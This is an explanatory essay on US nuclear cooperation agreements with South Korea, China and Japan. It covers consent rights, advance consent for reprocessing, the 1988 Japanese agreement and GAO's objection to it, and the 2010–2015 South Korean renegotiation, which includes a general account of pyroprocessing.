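# Renewing the US Nuclear Agreements with South Korea, China and Japan, and What the Record Suggests for Time-Limited AI Compute Deals

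## How US nuclear agreements work and what happens when they expire

American law requires the United States to have a nuclear cooperation agreement with a foreign partner before any significant nuclear export to that partner, including reactors, major reactor parts and nuclear fuel. Officials usually call these pacts 123 agreements, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. There were 23 in effect in early 2014, according to Aftergood's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015). Most have a time limit, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Details*.

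Three important US nuclear agreements reached the end of their terms in the 2010s. South Korea's was due to expire in March 2014, but the two governments extended it for two years and then replaced it in November 2015. China's was due to expire in December 2015, and a new thirty-year agreement replaced it that October. The first thirty-year term of Japan's agreement ended in July 2018, but the agreement stayed in force because, under its text, it continues until one side gives notice.

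An end date may give the supplier bargaining power, because the supplier can refuse to renew the agreement unless the partner accepts terms more favorable to the supplier. How much power it gives depends on what stops when the agreement expires and what continues.

### From uranium ore to plutonium

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas and spins it through a series of centrifuges, each of which draws off gas slightly richer in uranium-235 than it took in. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can reach that level if the operator keeps feeding the product back through. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes well over half the work needed to reach weapons grade.

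A fuel factory presses the enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in long metal tubes called fuel rods. While a rod is in a reactor, which takes years, some of its uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Spent fuel therefore contains roughly 1 per cent plutonium, mixed with leftover uranium and with waste products so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle the rod.

Reprocessing removes that protection. The plant chops up the rods, dissolves them in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Countries do this to get more energy out of the uranium they bought, usually by mixing the plutonium with uranium oxide to make MOX fuel, and sometimes to leave less waste to bury. But separated plutonium can also be used to make bombs. Under the guarding rules annexed to the US–Japanese agreement, fresh reactor fuel needs only a site with controlled access, while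 two kilograms or more of separated plutonium needs vetted staff and guards in close contact with an armed or other official response force.

In both technologies, the same kind of plant can make the civil or the military product, depending on how the owner runs it and where the product goes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) to watch for diversion, meaning the use of civil material in a military programme. Safeguards can reveal diversion, but they cannot stop a government that already has the plant and the plutonium from using them for weapons, so the United States has also wanted a say in whether its partners separate plutonium at all.

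### A framework, with licences to follow

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act barred all nuclear exports, and the 1954 Act allowed them to countries that accepted a few conditions (Nephew 2020, *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*). After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress added more conditions in 1978. A partner must now accept safeguards, keep the material secure and not use it for weapons or any other military purpose. It must ask the United States for permission before transferring, enriching or reprocessing the material, and the United States must approve where the most sensitive kinds are stored. The United States must also have the right to demand its exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons safeguards.

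An agreement on these terms makes export permits possible but does not itself authorise any transfer. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Department of Energy must still license each transfer, and the export of reactor technology (designs and know-how) needs a separate authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. The agreement does not require American companies to sell or foreign utilities to buy.

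There have been exceptions on fuel. Under the 1972 *Agreement for Cooperation* between the United States and South Korea, the US Atomic Energy Commission agreed to supply all the enriched uranium that listed South Korean power reactors required, up to a total of 12,900 kilograms of uranium-235. The 2015 agreement with South Korea stops short of promising delivery. *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (Obama, 2015) described the commitment as a duty to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps towards a reliable supply.

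### One fuel rod, followed to the end

Under the 1987 *Agreement for Cooperation* between the United States and Japan, when an American company plans to ship a fuel rod to a Japanese utility, Washington first notifies Tokyo in writing, and Tokyo confirms in writing that it will hold the rod subject to the agreement. Once the rod arrives in Japan, it is US-obligated material, and the agreement's conditions apply to it.

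The utility needs no further permission to use the rod in a reactor. After a few years, the rod contains about twenty grams of plutonium. That plutonium is also US-obligated, because the conditions cover material produced using what the United States supplied.

The utility may leave the spent rod in its cooling pool for as long as it likes, but doing more with it is subject to consent rights, which let the US approve or refuse. The utility needs American agreement to send the rod to a reprocessing plant in France or to have it reprocessed in Japan. Once a plant has separated the twenty grams of plutonium, both governments must agree on the building that stores them, and agree again before a factory turns them into MOX fuel. The obligation ends only when the IAEA finds that the material is consumed, too diluted to use or practicably irrecoverable, when both governments agree to release it,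 or when it leaves Japan with American approval.

Twenty grams of plutonium is far too little for a bomb. The IAEA plans its inspections around eight kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might take. Obtaining that much would mean reprocessing about 400 such rods, and a large reactor holds about fifty thousand at a time.

Reactors often use fuel from several countries, so the two sides need a rule for deciding how much of the plutonium is US-obligated. If the reactor came from the United States, all the plutonium made in it is US-obligated, whoever sold the fuel. If the reactor came from elsewhere but some of its fuel is American, the two governments can count the plutonium in proportion. The State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (2015) sets out the formula in an annexed minute, under which the obligated share of the plutonium equals the US-supplied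 share of the nuclear material used to make it. For example, if a quarter of the uranium in a Chinese-designed reactor is American, a quarter of the plutonium is US-obligated.

US conditions don't apply to material with no American link, so a partner may enrich or reprocess it without asking Washington. The best-known exception is the United Arab Emirates, which, according to the National Academies, accepted the conditions for every nuclear facility and all weapons-usable material under its jurisdiction. The agreements with South Korea, China and Japan don't extend that far.

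Asking for US approval each time is awkward for a country that plans to build a reprocessing plant, which costs billions of dollars and should run for decades. Advance consent solves this problem for the partner because the United States approves once, for a long period. The Japanese agreement obliges both governments to make arrangements that settle reprocessing, storage and transfer questions on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis". Critics in Washington disputed the legality of this formula at the time. The Arms Control Association reported in 2015 that Japan, India and Euratom, the European nuclear community, had all received consent for the life of their agreements. Congress was then considering a similar grant to China, and South Korea had been seeking one.

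The grants differ in strength. In the Chinese agreement, the two governments consent to reprocessing but must also agree on "arrangements and procedures" before the right takes effect. South Korea got a process that could lead to approval later. Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state who presented that agreement to the Senate, explained in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman* (2015) that any advance consent would require satisfactory results from joint studies and then a further written agreement.

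Whether a partner needs consent case by case or has it in advance affects bargaining. If the partner must ask each time, Washington can hold up a project by doing nothing. Under South Korea's 1972 agreement, for example, reprocessing required both governments to determine jointly that safeguards could be effective, and the United States could decline to join in that determination. Once Washington has given advance consent, it must act to withdraw the approval, and the partner may already have built a plant in reliance on it.

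### What stops and what goes on

The simplest ending is a lapse, in which the agreement's term runs out and nobody has arranged anything else. American regulators can then no longer license reactors, major components or fuel for that partner, so those exports stop. Aftergood lists Iran, Israel, Venezuela and Vietnam among the countries whose agreements lapsed. Vietnam has since concluded another, so a lapse need not be permanent.

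After an agreement expires, the reactors and fuel already delivered stay where they are, and the duties attached to them, called surviving obligations, continue. In the 2015 agreement with China, the articles on storage, onward transfer, reprocessing, physical protection, military use and safeguards remain in force as long as any covered item is in the country, unless both governments agree that the item has become unusable or irrecoverable. The *Agreement Between the United States and China for Cooperation* (1985) had a shorter clause with much the same effect. Since the main kind of plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, these duties have no practical end date.

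After a lapse, therefore, the partner keeps the American material but is still restricted in how it can use it. The United States can demand items back from Japan only after a breach or a nuclear explosion, and it must consult Japan first and pay fair market value for what it takes. The article on disputes in China's 2015 agreement contains no comparable right. Its remedy is to suspend or end cooperation, which would be of little use once a lapse had already ended it.

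Terminating an agreement also does not clearly withdraw advance consent. In the agreement with Japan, the article obliging both countries to maintain long-term approvals is among the provisions that survive termination "to the extent applicable". The meaning of that qualifier is open to argument, but the article's inclusion makes it hard to conclude that the approvals end automatically with the agreement.

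If negotiators run short of time, the governments can agree to a short extension. Exports, licensing and all existing duties continue on the old terms, but the disagreement that made the extension necessary remains unresolved. South Korea's agreement would have expired on 19 March 2014, the date given in *New ROK-U.S. Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), a Korean law-journal article. The two governments exchanged the notes extending it on 17 and 18 March, according to the State Department's *Atomic energy* (2014). Both houses of Congress had unanimously approved the extra two years to avoid a break in nuclear trade, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *U.S.-South Korea Relations* (2015).

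A successor agreement is a newly negotiated replacement. Licensing continues without a gap if the new agreement enters into force in time, which may not happen. The National Academies give an average of 400 days from the first memorandum to entry into force, and a decade or more for some new partners. A successor can also change the rules for items already delivered, which a lapse cannot do. In 1985 Washington and Beijing agreed that bilateral safeguards between two nuclear-weapon states were unnecessary. When the 2015 agreement replaced the old one, everything still covered by the 1985 terms came under the new terms, which tightened the rules by requiring IAEA safeguards and loosened them by giving conditional advance consent to reprocess.

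The president must submit a successor agreement to Congress for two review periods totalling 90 days of continuous session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2016). The agreement may then take effect unless Congress has passed legislation to block it, which the president can veto. An existing agreement that continues automatically requires no vote.

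Japan's agreement ends in that last way. After the first thirty years it stays in force until one government gives six months' written notice, and licences, exports, consent rights and advance consent all continue until then. Either side may ask for talks about amending or replacing the text, but the other loses nothing by delaying them. South Korea's 2015 agreement also renews automatically, but only once and for five years, unless either side objects at least two years before the first term ends. The two governments must also consult soon after the seventeenth anniversary on whether to seek a longer extension, so they should take up the question in late 2032, well before the deadline.

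The older South Korean and Chinese agreements, by contrast, would have lapsed if the governments had done nothing. Of the agreements now in force, only China's would still lapse by default at the end of its first term. The table takes its terms from the Japanese and Chinese treaty texts and from Obama's message on the South Korean agreement. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) gives the South Korean agreement's starting date.

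| Partner | In force | Length of term | If neither side acts at expiry | Notice needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25 November 2015 to November 2035 | 20 years | Renews once for 5 years, then lapses | 2 years before expiry, to prevent the renewal |
| China | 29 October 2015 to October 2045 | 30 years | Lapses | 1 year, at any time |
| Japan | Since July 1988; first term ended July 2018 | 30 years | Continues indefinitely | 6 months, to take effect at the end of the first term or later |

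## Japan's 1988 agreement: approval for reprocessing given thirty years ahead

Japan's agreement took effect in July 1988 together with an Implementing Agreement. The latter gave Japan US consent, for as long as the main agreement lasted, to reprocess US-obligated material, store the plutonium and ship spent fuel to Europe. Until then Japan had needed permission each time. Other partners compared their own terms with Japan's, and South Korea later complained of unequal treatment.

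### One request at a time

*Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1979), a record of hearings by the House Committee on International Relations, shows how the older system worked. In 1978 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) wanted to send 126 spent fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) to Windscale in England for reprocessing. On 17 August the executive branch told Congress that it meant to approve the transfer, which started a waiting period of fifteen legislative days.

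The Carter administration's policy was to approve such transfers only as a last resort, when a reactor might otherwise have to shut down because it lacked space for its spent fuel. The argument in Washington was therefore about how much room was left in a Japanese cooling pool. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, testified that the pool was built for 820 assemblies, already held 151 and had 118 unusable positions. If TEPCO moved the reactor's whole core of 548 assemblies into the pool for maintenance, three positions would remain. TEPCO said Japanese rules required it to keep room for a full core at all times. Cochran replied that this made no sense while the core was already in the pool, and that TEPCO had eight months to fit denser racks.

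The Department of Energy had also treated the reprocessing plant planned for Windscale as exempt from a proliferation test that Congress had passed that year, although the plant had not yet been built. Jonathan Bingham, who chaired the hearings, wrote to the president about the basis for the approval. The administration then delayed its final decision, even though the waiting period was about to end, and the department revised its analysis.

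Even with such scrutiny, the United States had granted every Japanese request for plutonium use, according to *Testimony*, which Milhollin (1988) gave to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in opposition to the new agreement. But the right to refuse let Washington set conditions. Milhollin said that in the early 1980s Japan tried to ship 250 kilograms of plutonium from France through the Strait of Malacca, where pirates operated, with one or two guards aboard. The United States withheld consent until Japanese, American and French warships were ready to escort the freighter.

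### Why Japan received advance consent

The 1968 agreement was not due to expire until 2003. The United States reopened it early because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the president to renegotiate existing agreements and add stricter conditions. Japan could have kept the old terms for another fifteen years, so the United States had no deadline to use as pressure. Advance consent gave Japan a reason to accept the new conditions, which is probably much of why the United States agreed to it.

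American officials had disagreed about Japanese reprocessing for years. According to the National Security Archive (2018), some senior figures under Carter wanted to let Japan reprocess US-supplied fuel, while others expected Japan to accumulate far more plutonium than its reactors could use. The Reagan administration sided with the first group. Reagan gave his reasons in a message to Congress on 9 November 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). He wrote that Japan was a close ally, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a strong supporter of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it needed to plan its energy supply decades ahead. He also noted that the 1978 Act called for the United States to show that it was a reliable supplier.

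Reagan also made a commercial argument, saying that nuclear exports to Japan could reach $1 billion or more a year. Milhollin put the likely figure at $260 million to $435 million, citing Department of Energy estimates, and pointed out that Japan wanted plutonium so it could buy less American fuel. He expected Japan to extract over 80 tonnes of plutonium by 2000 and to need about 10 for its reactors. More than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium was then under US control, so Washington could still have prevented much of that extraction by withholding consent.

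### What the United States approved

Article 5 of the 1987 *Agreement for Cooperation* lets Japan reprocess US-obligated material "if the parties agree", and the Implementing Agreement is the long-term arrangement that Article 11 requires. The Implementing Agreement works through four lists of facilities. *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes these lists.

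| List | Facilities on it at the start | What the United States approved |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 1 | Tokai-mura reprocessing plant and associated facilities; Sellafield (formerly Windscale) in Britain; La Hague in France | Reprocessing, turning plutonium into fuel, storage |
| Annex 2 | Two experimental reactors (Fugen and Joyo), two power reactors holding MOX fuel, three research assemblies | Storing plutonium |
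| Annex 3 | Ordinary power reactors | Sending spent fuel to an Annex 1 plant |
| Annex 4 | Plants in Japan planned or under construction | Nothing until Japan moves the plant to another list |

Japan could bring plutonium back from Britain and France in shipments of two kilograms or more if it gave written notice each time and followed agreed rules for guarding the cargo.

To start up a new reprocessing plant, Japan moves it from Annex 4 to Annex 1 by written notice. In the notice, Japan gives the plant's owner, location, capacity and expected starting date. Japan also states that it has agreed on safeguards with the IAEA and that these follow a "safeguards concept", a general outline that the two governments have settled for that type of plant. The United States must reply within thirty days, but it cannot refuse, because its reply is "limited to a statement that such notification has been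 received". A plant outside Japan can join Annex 1 only if both governments agree.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected to this procedure. Its chairman told the House committee that it did not seem prudent to approve plants nobody had built, with safeguards nobody had fully developed (Zech 1988). The safeguards concepts set no numerical standard of performance. The commission understood that for a large plant the inspection goal, the quantity whose loss inspectors aim to detect, could exceed 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is enough for a dozen bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of eight kilograms per bomb. The commission wanted either firm numbers or a right to review each plant's safeguards, but it accepted that the agreement met every requirement in the statute.

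### The Comptroller General's opinion

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, disagreed. Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had asked him in January 1988 whether the approvals complied with the Atomic Energy Act, and he replied on 29 February.

Two sections of the Act were at issue. Section 123 requires each partner to guarantee the United States a right of consent over reprocessing and transfer. Section 131 governs the individual approvals. The secretaries of energy and state must find that an approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation before they let a country without nuclear weapons reprocess or take back more than 500 grams of separated plutonium. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of any diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. The Secretary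 of Energy must then report to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and wait fifteen days of continuous session.

GAO found nothing in the Act that forbids approval in advance. The Act does not specify which document must contain an approval or require a separate review of every request. But if approvals in an agreement were exempt from section 131, any administration could avoid the timely warning test by putting its approvals there. GAO concluded that an agreement containing such approvals must satisfy both section 123 and section 131.

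GAO held that Japan's guarantee under section 123 was empty. The main text required US approval for reprocessing, but the Implementing Agreement, in the same package, gave that approval for thirty years. GAO contrasted this with the 1984 and 1985 agreements with Sweden, Norway and Finland. Those countries also had thirty-year approval, but only to send spent fuel to Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons. They still needed US approval to bring the plutonium home.

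This part of the opinion is open to challenge. Once GAO accepted that the government may approve reprocessing in advance without reviewing each request, the dispute was over how much the government could approve at once. The Act gives no figure, so GAO relied on the Act's structure and history.

The timely warning argument is harder to answer. The test compares how long the United States would need to discover a diversion and respond with how long the other country would need to make a weapon. Milhollin told the committee that plutonium oxide could become a weapon in one to three weeks, while the IAEA took months to evaluate and report a discrepancy. The Departments of State and Energy acknowledged that Japan had enough material for a bomb and much of the necessary technology, but argued that Japan would still have to reassign key people and obtain special equipment from abroad, and that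 Washington would notice these steps and any change in Japanese politics. GAO allowed political evidence to count only where it would help the United States detect a plan or respond in time, not as a substitute for estimating how quickly Japan could build a weapon.

GAO mainly argued that nobody could make such a comparison covering the next thirty years. Japan's technical abilities, the time needed to make a weapon, the quality of safeguards and relations with Washington could all change. Some of the plants did not yet exist, and engineers had not yet designed the casks for flying plutonium from Europe. The Act applies the same test to every country without nuclear weapons, however advanced or friendly, so the objection did not depend on distrust of Japan.

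GAO proposed using section 131(a)(3) of the Act. Under it, the agreement would set out in advance the conditions for approval. Japan would still submit requests, but the United States would process them faster, and Congress would keep its fifteen-day review.

In its legal analysis, the administration had already considered this option and found no substantive difference between promising to approve under stated conditions and approving at once for as long as the conditions held. It added that Congress lost nothing, because Congress could review a new agreement for up to ninety days but a single approval for only fifteen. GAO replied that under the administration's version, the executive branch alone would judge whether Japan still met the conditions.

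### How the agreement took effect anyway

By then majorities of both foreign affairs committees had written to Reagan, fifteen senators on 17 December 1987 and twenty-three House members four days later. They asked him to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it with a formal exemption from the Act's requirements. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it, so Reagan would have had to win a vote in each house.

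Reagan had sent the agreement to Congress without an exemption, on the ground that it met all the requirements, so opponents needed to pass a law to stop it. Congress had said in 1985 that it expected presidents to seek an exemption when either committee called for one, but GAO accepted that this was not binding. A lawsuit also looked unlikely to succeed. Senator Alan Cranston and others had sued over the advance consent in the Nordic agreements, and in 1985 a federal judge dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide.

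In January 1988 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee sent the full Senate a resolution declaring the thirty-year consent inconsistent with the Act. The committee voted 15 to 3 against the agreement, according to Science for Peace's *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Terrorism*, a campaigners' account. On 21 March the Senate rejected a binding resolution of disapproval by 53 to 30, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 486*. Japan's parliament ratified the agreement in May, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

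GAO's reading of the law therefore never prevailed in practice. Senator John Glenn, a main author of the 1978 Act, complained in *America's Sensitive Nuclear Technology* (Glenn 1995) that successive administrations had made timely warning "virtually meaningless". His two examples were cooperation with Japan and with Euratom.

### The power to suspend

The United States kept a way to withdraw its consent. Either government may suspend the approvals, wholly or in part, to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. It may do so only in an "exceptional case", such as withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a serious breach of the treaty, of safeguards or of the agreement itself. Only the highest levels of government may decide to suspend, in "the most extreme circumstances", after consulting the other side and weighing the economic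 effects. The suspension must be as narrow and short as possible, and during it the two governments may approve activities case by case.

Zech's commission considered this suspension power useful because Washington could stop dangerous activities without ending the whole agreement. Milhollin thought it had no legal significance, since every example in the text was a breach that would entitle the United States to suspend anyway. He was probably too dismissive, because the words "such as" leave room for other cases, but he was right that the power was much weaker than the old consent right. Under the 1968 agreement, Washington could refuse consent before anything had gone wrong, and Japan could not call the refusal a breach. To suspend under the 1988 agreement, Washington would have to show that something grave had happened, and Japan could dispute that.

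### Fewer occasions to bargain

Japan's requests had been useful even though the United States had never turned one down. TEPCO had to explain why it needed to reprocess, and Japan had to arrange better protection for a cargo before it could sail. After 1988, Japan described the safeguards at a new plant in its notices but did not have to say what the plutonium was for. Under GAO's faster approvals, the United States would still have made a decision at each step, and so would have had a chance to set terms.

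The agreement also limits how the United States may use the rights it kept. In a minute signed with the main text, both governments promise not to use the provisions on storage, transfer, reprocessing, enrichment, physical protection or safeguards to interfere with each other's nuclear policy.

The United States could still bargain when Japan wanted something the approvals did not cover, as happened almost immediately. The original plan was to fly plutonium from Europe to Japan, but in September 1988 the administration submitted revisions to allow shipment by sea, and Congress had fifteen days to object, the Los Angeles Times reported. Reprocessing at a listed plant in Japan required no such revision. Short of an exceptional case, the United States could ask for talks about it but had little to withhold until the first term ended in 2018.

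## South Korea, 2010 to 2015: a missed deadline and a postponed decision

When the United States sought new conditions in Japan's agreement in the 1980s, Japan could have kept the old ones. South Korea was in a weaker position because it wanted the approvals that Japan had, and its own agreement would lapse in March 2014 unless the two governments extended or replaced it.

The United States and South Korea began nuclear cooperation with a 1956 agreement under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme (Korea Economic Institute, 2026). The 1972 agreement replaced it and entered into force in 1973. After an amendment in 1974, it was to run for 41 years, with no clause for automatic renewal, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) in *米韓原子力協力協定改定の論点について* ("Issues in Revising the US–South Korean Nuclear Agreement"). *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement in South Korea* (2019),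 the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 1 October 2015, includes Assistant Secretary of State Countryman's remark that the old agreement reflected "a one-way street", on which the United States sold and South Korea bought. By the time of the hearing, South Korea had 23 reactors running, was building four more at home and had sold four to the United Arab Emirates.

The old terms still required American permission for minor work. South Korean technicians examine used fuel in a shielded laboratory, the Post Irradiation Examination Facility, to see how it behaved in the reactor. Because this changes the "form or content" of the fuel, the two governments first had to determine jointly that safeguards could work there. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2014) gave public notice on 23 May of one such determination, which could not take effect before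 9 June.

### What each side wanted

Negotiations opened in 2010. Park Robyug, who led the South Korean team from 2011, described them in a talk to industry leaders soon after they ended. In that talk, *새로운 한·미 원자력 협력* ("New Korea–US Nuclear Cooperation"), Park (2015) recalled that the Americans seemed to want a simple negotiation based on their standard form of agreement. He spent much of the first year or two explaining why that would not be enough. South Korea had three aims: more options for dealing with spent fuel, a secure supply of fresh fuel, and easier exports of reactors containing American parts or technology.

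The first two aims led to the main dispute. South Korea wanted advance consent to reprocess US-origin spent fuel and to enrich US-supplied uranium, according to remarks in *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2013), published by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul.

Japan's terms shaped what the South Korean public expected. In the retrospective *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, Park (2025) sums up the mood as "If Japan can have it, why can't we?" Some South Koreans went further and wanted the country to recover its "nuclear sovereignty", which Park counted in 2015 among the excessive demands that had made the negotiations harder. Countryman told the senators that the American team knew people in Seoul would compare the result with Japan's, but that South Korea never demanded the same terms on that basis. The two accounts are compatible because Park describes domestic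 pressure on the South Korean negotiators, while Countryman describes what they said in the talks.

*U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a briefing for Congress (Nikitin and Holt, 2015), gives two reasons for the United States to refuse. American policy discouraged the spread of fuel-making technology to more countries, and officials worried about the effect on efforts to disarm North Korea.

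Washington could also use the first reason to answer the comparison with Japan. Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, observed that advance permission to reprocess had gone only to places that already had the technology, namely India, Japan and Western Europe. South Korea had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so consent would have helped create a new capability. The distinction is real, but it favors countries that built their plants before asking for consent.

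The second reason goes back to 1992, when North and South Korea jointly declared that neither would possess reprocessing or enrichment facilities. North Korea later developed both. South Korea had complied, and a plant there would have made it harder to insist that the North give up its own. Cardin asked whether pyroprocessing would break the declaration, though he admitted that the North's conduct made the question awkward. Countryman replied that joint research did not, but that if South Korea proposed a commercial-scale plant, "we would have some hard decisions to make".

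South Korea had also done undeclared nuclear work. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. This may have made some American officials more cautious, but no senator mentioned it at the 2015 hearing, and Countryman praised the country's non-proliferation record.

### How pyroprocessing works

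South Korean researchers were developing pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and electric current. The country did not plan to build a conventional reprocessing plant like Japan's, which dissolves fuel in acid. Pyroprocessing has four main stages.

1. Operators chop up the spent fuel rods and heat the pellets until they crumble into powder. The heat drives off some of the radioactive gases.
2. In oxide reduction, they lower the powder in a basket into molten lithium chloride at about 650°C and pass a current through it. The current strips the oxygen from the fuel and leaves metal. Caesium and strontium, which produce much of the heat in spent fuel, dissolve in the salt. The uranium and plutonium stay together in the basket.
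3. In electrorefining, operators put the metal into a second bath of molten salt, at about 500°C. The current dissolves the uranium, plutonium and similar heavy elements. Uranium deposits more readily than plutonium on a solid electrode, so nearly pure uranium builds up there and operators can remove it.
4. To recover the plutonium, operators switch to an electrode of liquid cadmium. Plutonium binds to cadmium, and so do neptunium, americium and curium, the other heavy elements that form in a reactor. They all collect in it together, along with some leftover uranium. Boiling off the cadmium leaves a metal that can fuel a fast reactor, a type designed to split these heavier elements.

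South Korean officials argued that the process was more resistant to proliferation than conventional reprocessing because it never separates plutonium by itself, the Arms Control Association reported. They also presented it as a way to ease the shortage of storage space for spent fuel. Uranium makes up more than 90 percent of spent fuel by weight. If a plant removed the uranium and the hottest waste, and fast reactors then consumed the plutonium and similar heavy elements, the country would have less long-lived waste to bury and could pack it more tightly.

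The storage argument depends on the fast reactors. South Korea had none, and until it built some it would have had to store the recovered metal as well as the contaminated salt, so pyroprocessing could not have emptied the cooling pools in the 2010s. The remarks at the Asan Institute similarly distinguished near-term problems with "proven, well understood solutions" from longer-term ones that could wait for more research. Countryman added that pyroprocessing had "huge economic costs" and that other ways of storing spent fuel were far cheaper.

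The US government treated pyroprocessing as a proliferation-sensitive technology. In the assessment that accompanied the 2015 agreement, it said the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, should do the same. The chemistry supports this view. The metal that pyroprocessing produces is far less radioactive than a spent fuel rod, so it is easier to handle. Most of the uranium has also been removed, so a government that wanted pure plutonium could separate it with ordinary wet chemistry in a much smaller plant than whole rods would require.

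The mixed metal is worse bomb material than plutonium from a conventional reprocessing plant but much better than an untouched fuel rod, so each side was right about the comparison it chose. The American objection is stronger because South Korea had neither kind of reprocessing plant, and its practical alternative was to leave the rods intact.

The negotiators could agree more easily on oxide reduction, because plutonium cannot be separated from the uranium at that stage. In 2011 the two governments had begun the Joint Fuel Cycle Study, a ten-year research programme on whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, economic and acceptable on proliferation grounds. A separate agreement governed the technology they exchanged for the study, including technology that US law classes as sensitive. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013) explained that the results might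 eventually apply to South Korea's US-obligated spent fuel. Its text excluded oxide reduction from the controlled category of "electrochemical recycling technology". Two years later the negotiators divided the process at the same point.

When asked why the United States was helping with such research, Countryman said the alternative was "to have them do it alone", and that Washington preferred to know what South Korea was doing. The study would not finish until about 2021, seven years after the agreement was due to expire. The Obama administration preferred to wait for the results before deciding on pyroprocessing, so the approaching deadline could not produce the decision South Korea wanted.

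### Two more years

In April 2013 the governments agreed to extend the old agreement by two years, citing "several complex technical issues", according to JAEA. The president needed authority from Congress for the extension. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *To Authorize the President to Extend the Term of the Agreement* (2013) explains that negotiators could not keep going until March 2014 because, by September 2013, there was no longer time to finish the text and complete the congressional review.

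The negotiators' practical deadline therefore came well before the treaty's expiry date. They gave up on meeting the first expiry date eleven months in advance, and when they initialled a new text in April 2015, the extended agreement again had eleven months left.

The committee warned that a lapse would stop American nuclear exports to South Korea and might damage relations with an important ally. South Korea's nuclear industry was "heavily dependent" on American equipment, technology and services. Most of the country's reactors had come from the United States or used American designs, and it had four more under construction and another eight planned.

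A lapse would also have disrupted business in a third country. In 2009 South Korea had beaten Westinghouse, among others, to a contract for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. According to Park, American officials had told Congress that Westinghouse was the frontrunner, and the defeat hurt their pride and made them more determined to support American exporters. Still, the South Korean reactors derived from a Westinghouse design, and American firms were to supply about $2 billion in components and services. The Export-Import Bank, which financed that share, estimated that the exports would support 5,000 jobs in 17 states, Nikitin and Holt reported. If American parts had stopped reaching South Korea, both the South Korean builder and its American suppliers would have had trouble fulfilling the contract.

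Fuel was probably a smaller worry. The United States supplied fuel services to South Korea, but Countryman said the world enrichment market had surplus capacity, so South Korean utilities could have sought other suppliers. Finding new suppliers of parts and technical support for American-designed reactors would have been harder.

Neither government could credibly threaten to let the agreement lapse, because both had so much to lose. This weakened the bargaining power an expiry date might otherwise have given the United States. South Korea could not use the deadline to extract advance consent either, because Washington could agree to a short extension while giving up very little.

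The extension bill changed only the agreement's expiration date. Two House subcommittees held a hearing on it in June 2013, and the full committee approved it by voice vote in July. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost the government less than $500,000 over five years. After both houses passed the bill, the two governments exchanged notes in March 2014, when the old agreement had almost expired.

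During the extra two years, trade continued on the existing terms, and South Korea still had to ask permission case by case. The May 2014 notice about the examination laboratory, for example, came two months into the extension. The delay hurt South Korea more than the United States because South Korea was waiting for better terms, but it also gave the negotiators time to work out a compromise. Countryman thanked Congress for "the extra time and space" and said the negotiators had gone over every sentence, partly to keep the agreement from being used for political advantage in either capital.

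### The terms agreed in 2015

The negotiators initialled the text in Seoul on 22 April 2015. On 15 June the South Korean foreign minister, Yun Byung-se, and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, signed it in Washington. The agreement contains a short treaty and a longer agreed minute, and most of the detail about spent fuel is in the minute and its annexes.

The compromise approved several activities immediately and set a procedure for deciding on the rest. The table covers activities with US-obligated material and draws on the treaty text and Park's two accounts.

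| Activity | Status from 2015 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Examining used fuel | Approved | At listed facilities, including future ones once listed |
| Research on oxide reduction | Approved | At existing listed facilities |
| Separating medical isotopes | Approved | At listed facilities, from low-enriched uranium |
| Sending spent fuel abroad for storage or reprocessing | Approved for Britain and France | Other destinations need written agreement, as do plans for what comes back |
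| Re-exporting American equipment, components and unused low-enriched uranium | Approved | To about forty countries that have their own agreements with the United States |
| Electrorefining and later stages of pyroprocessing | Left for later | Joint study, consultation, then written agreement |
| Enrichment | Left for later | Below 20 per cent uranium-235, after consultation and written agreement |

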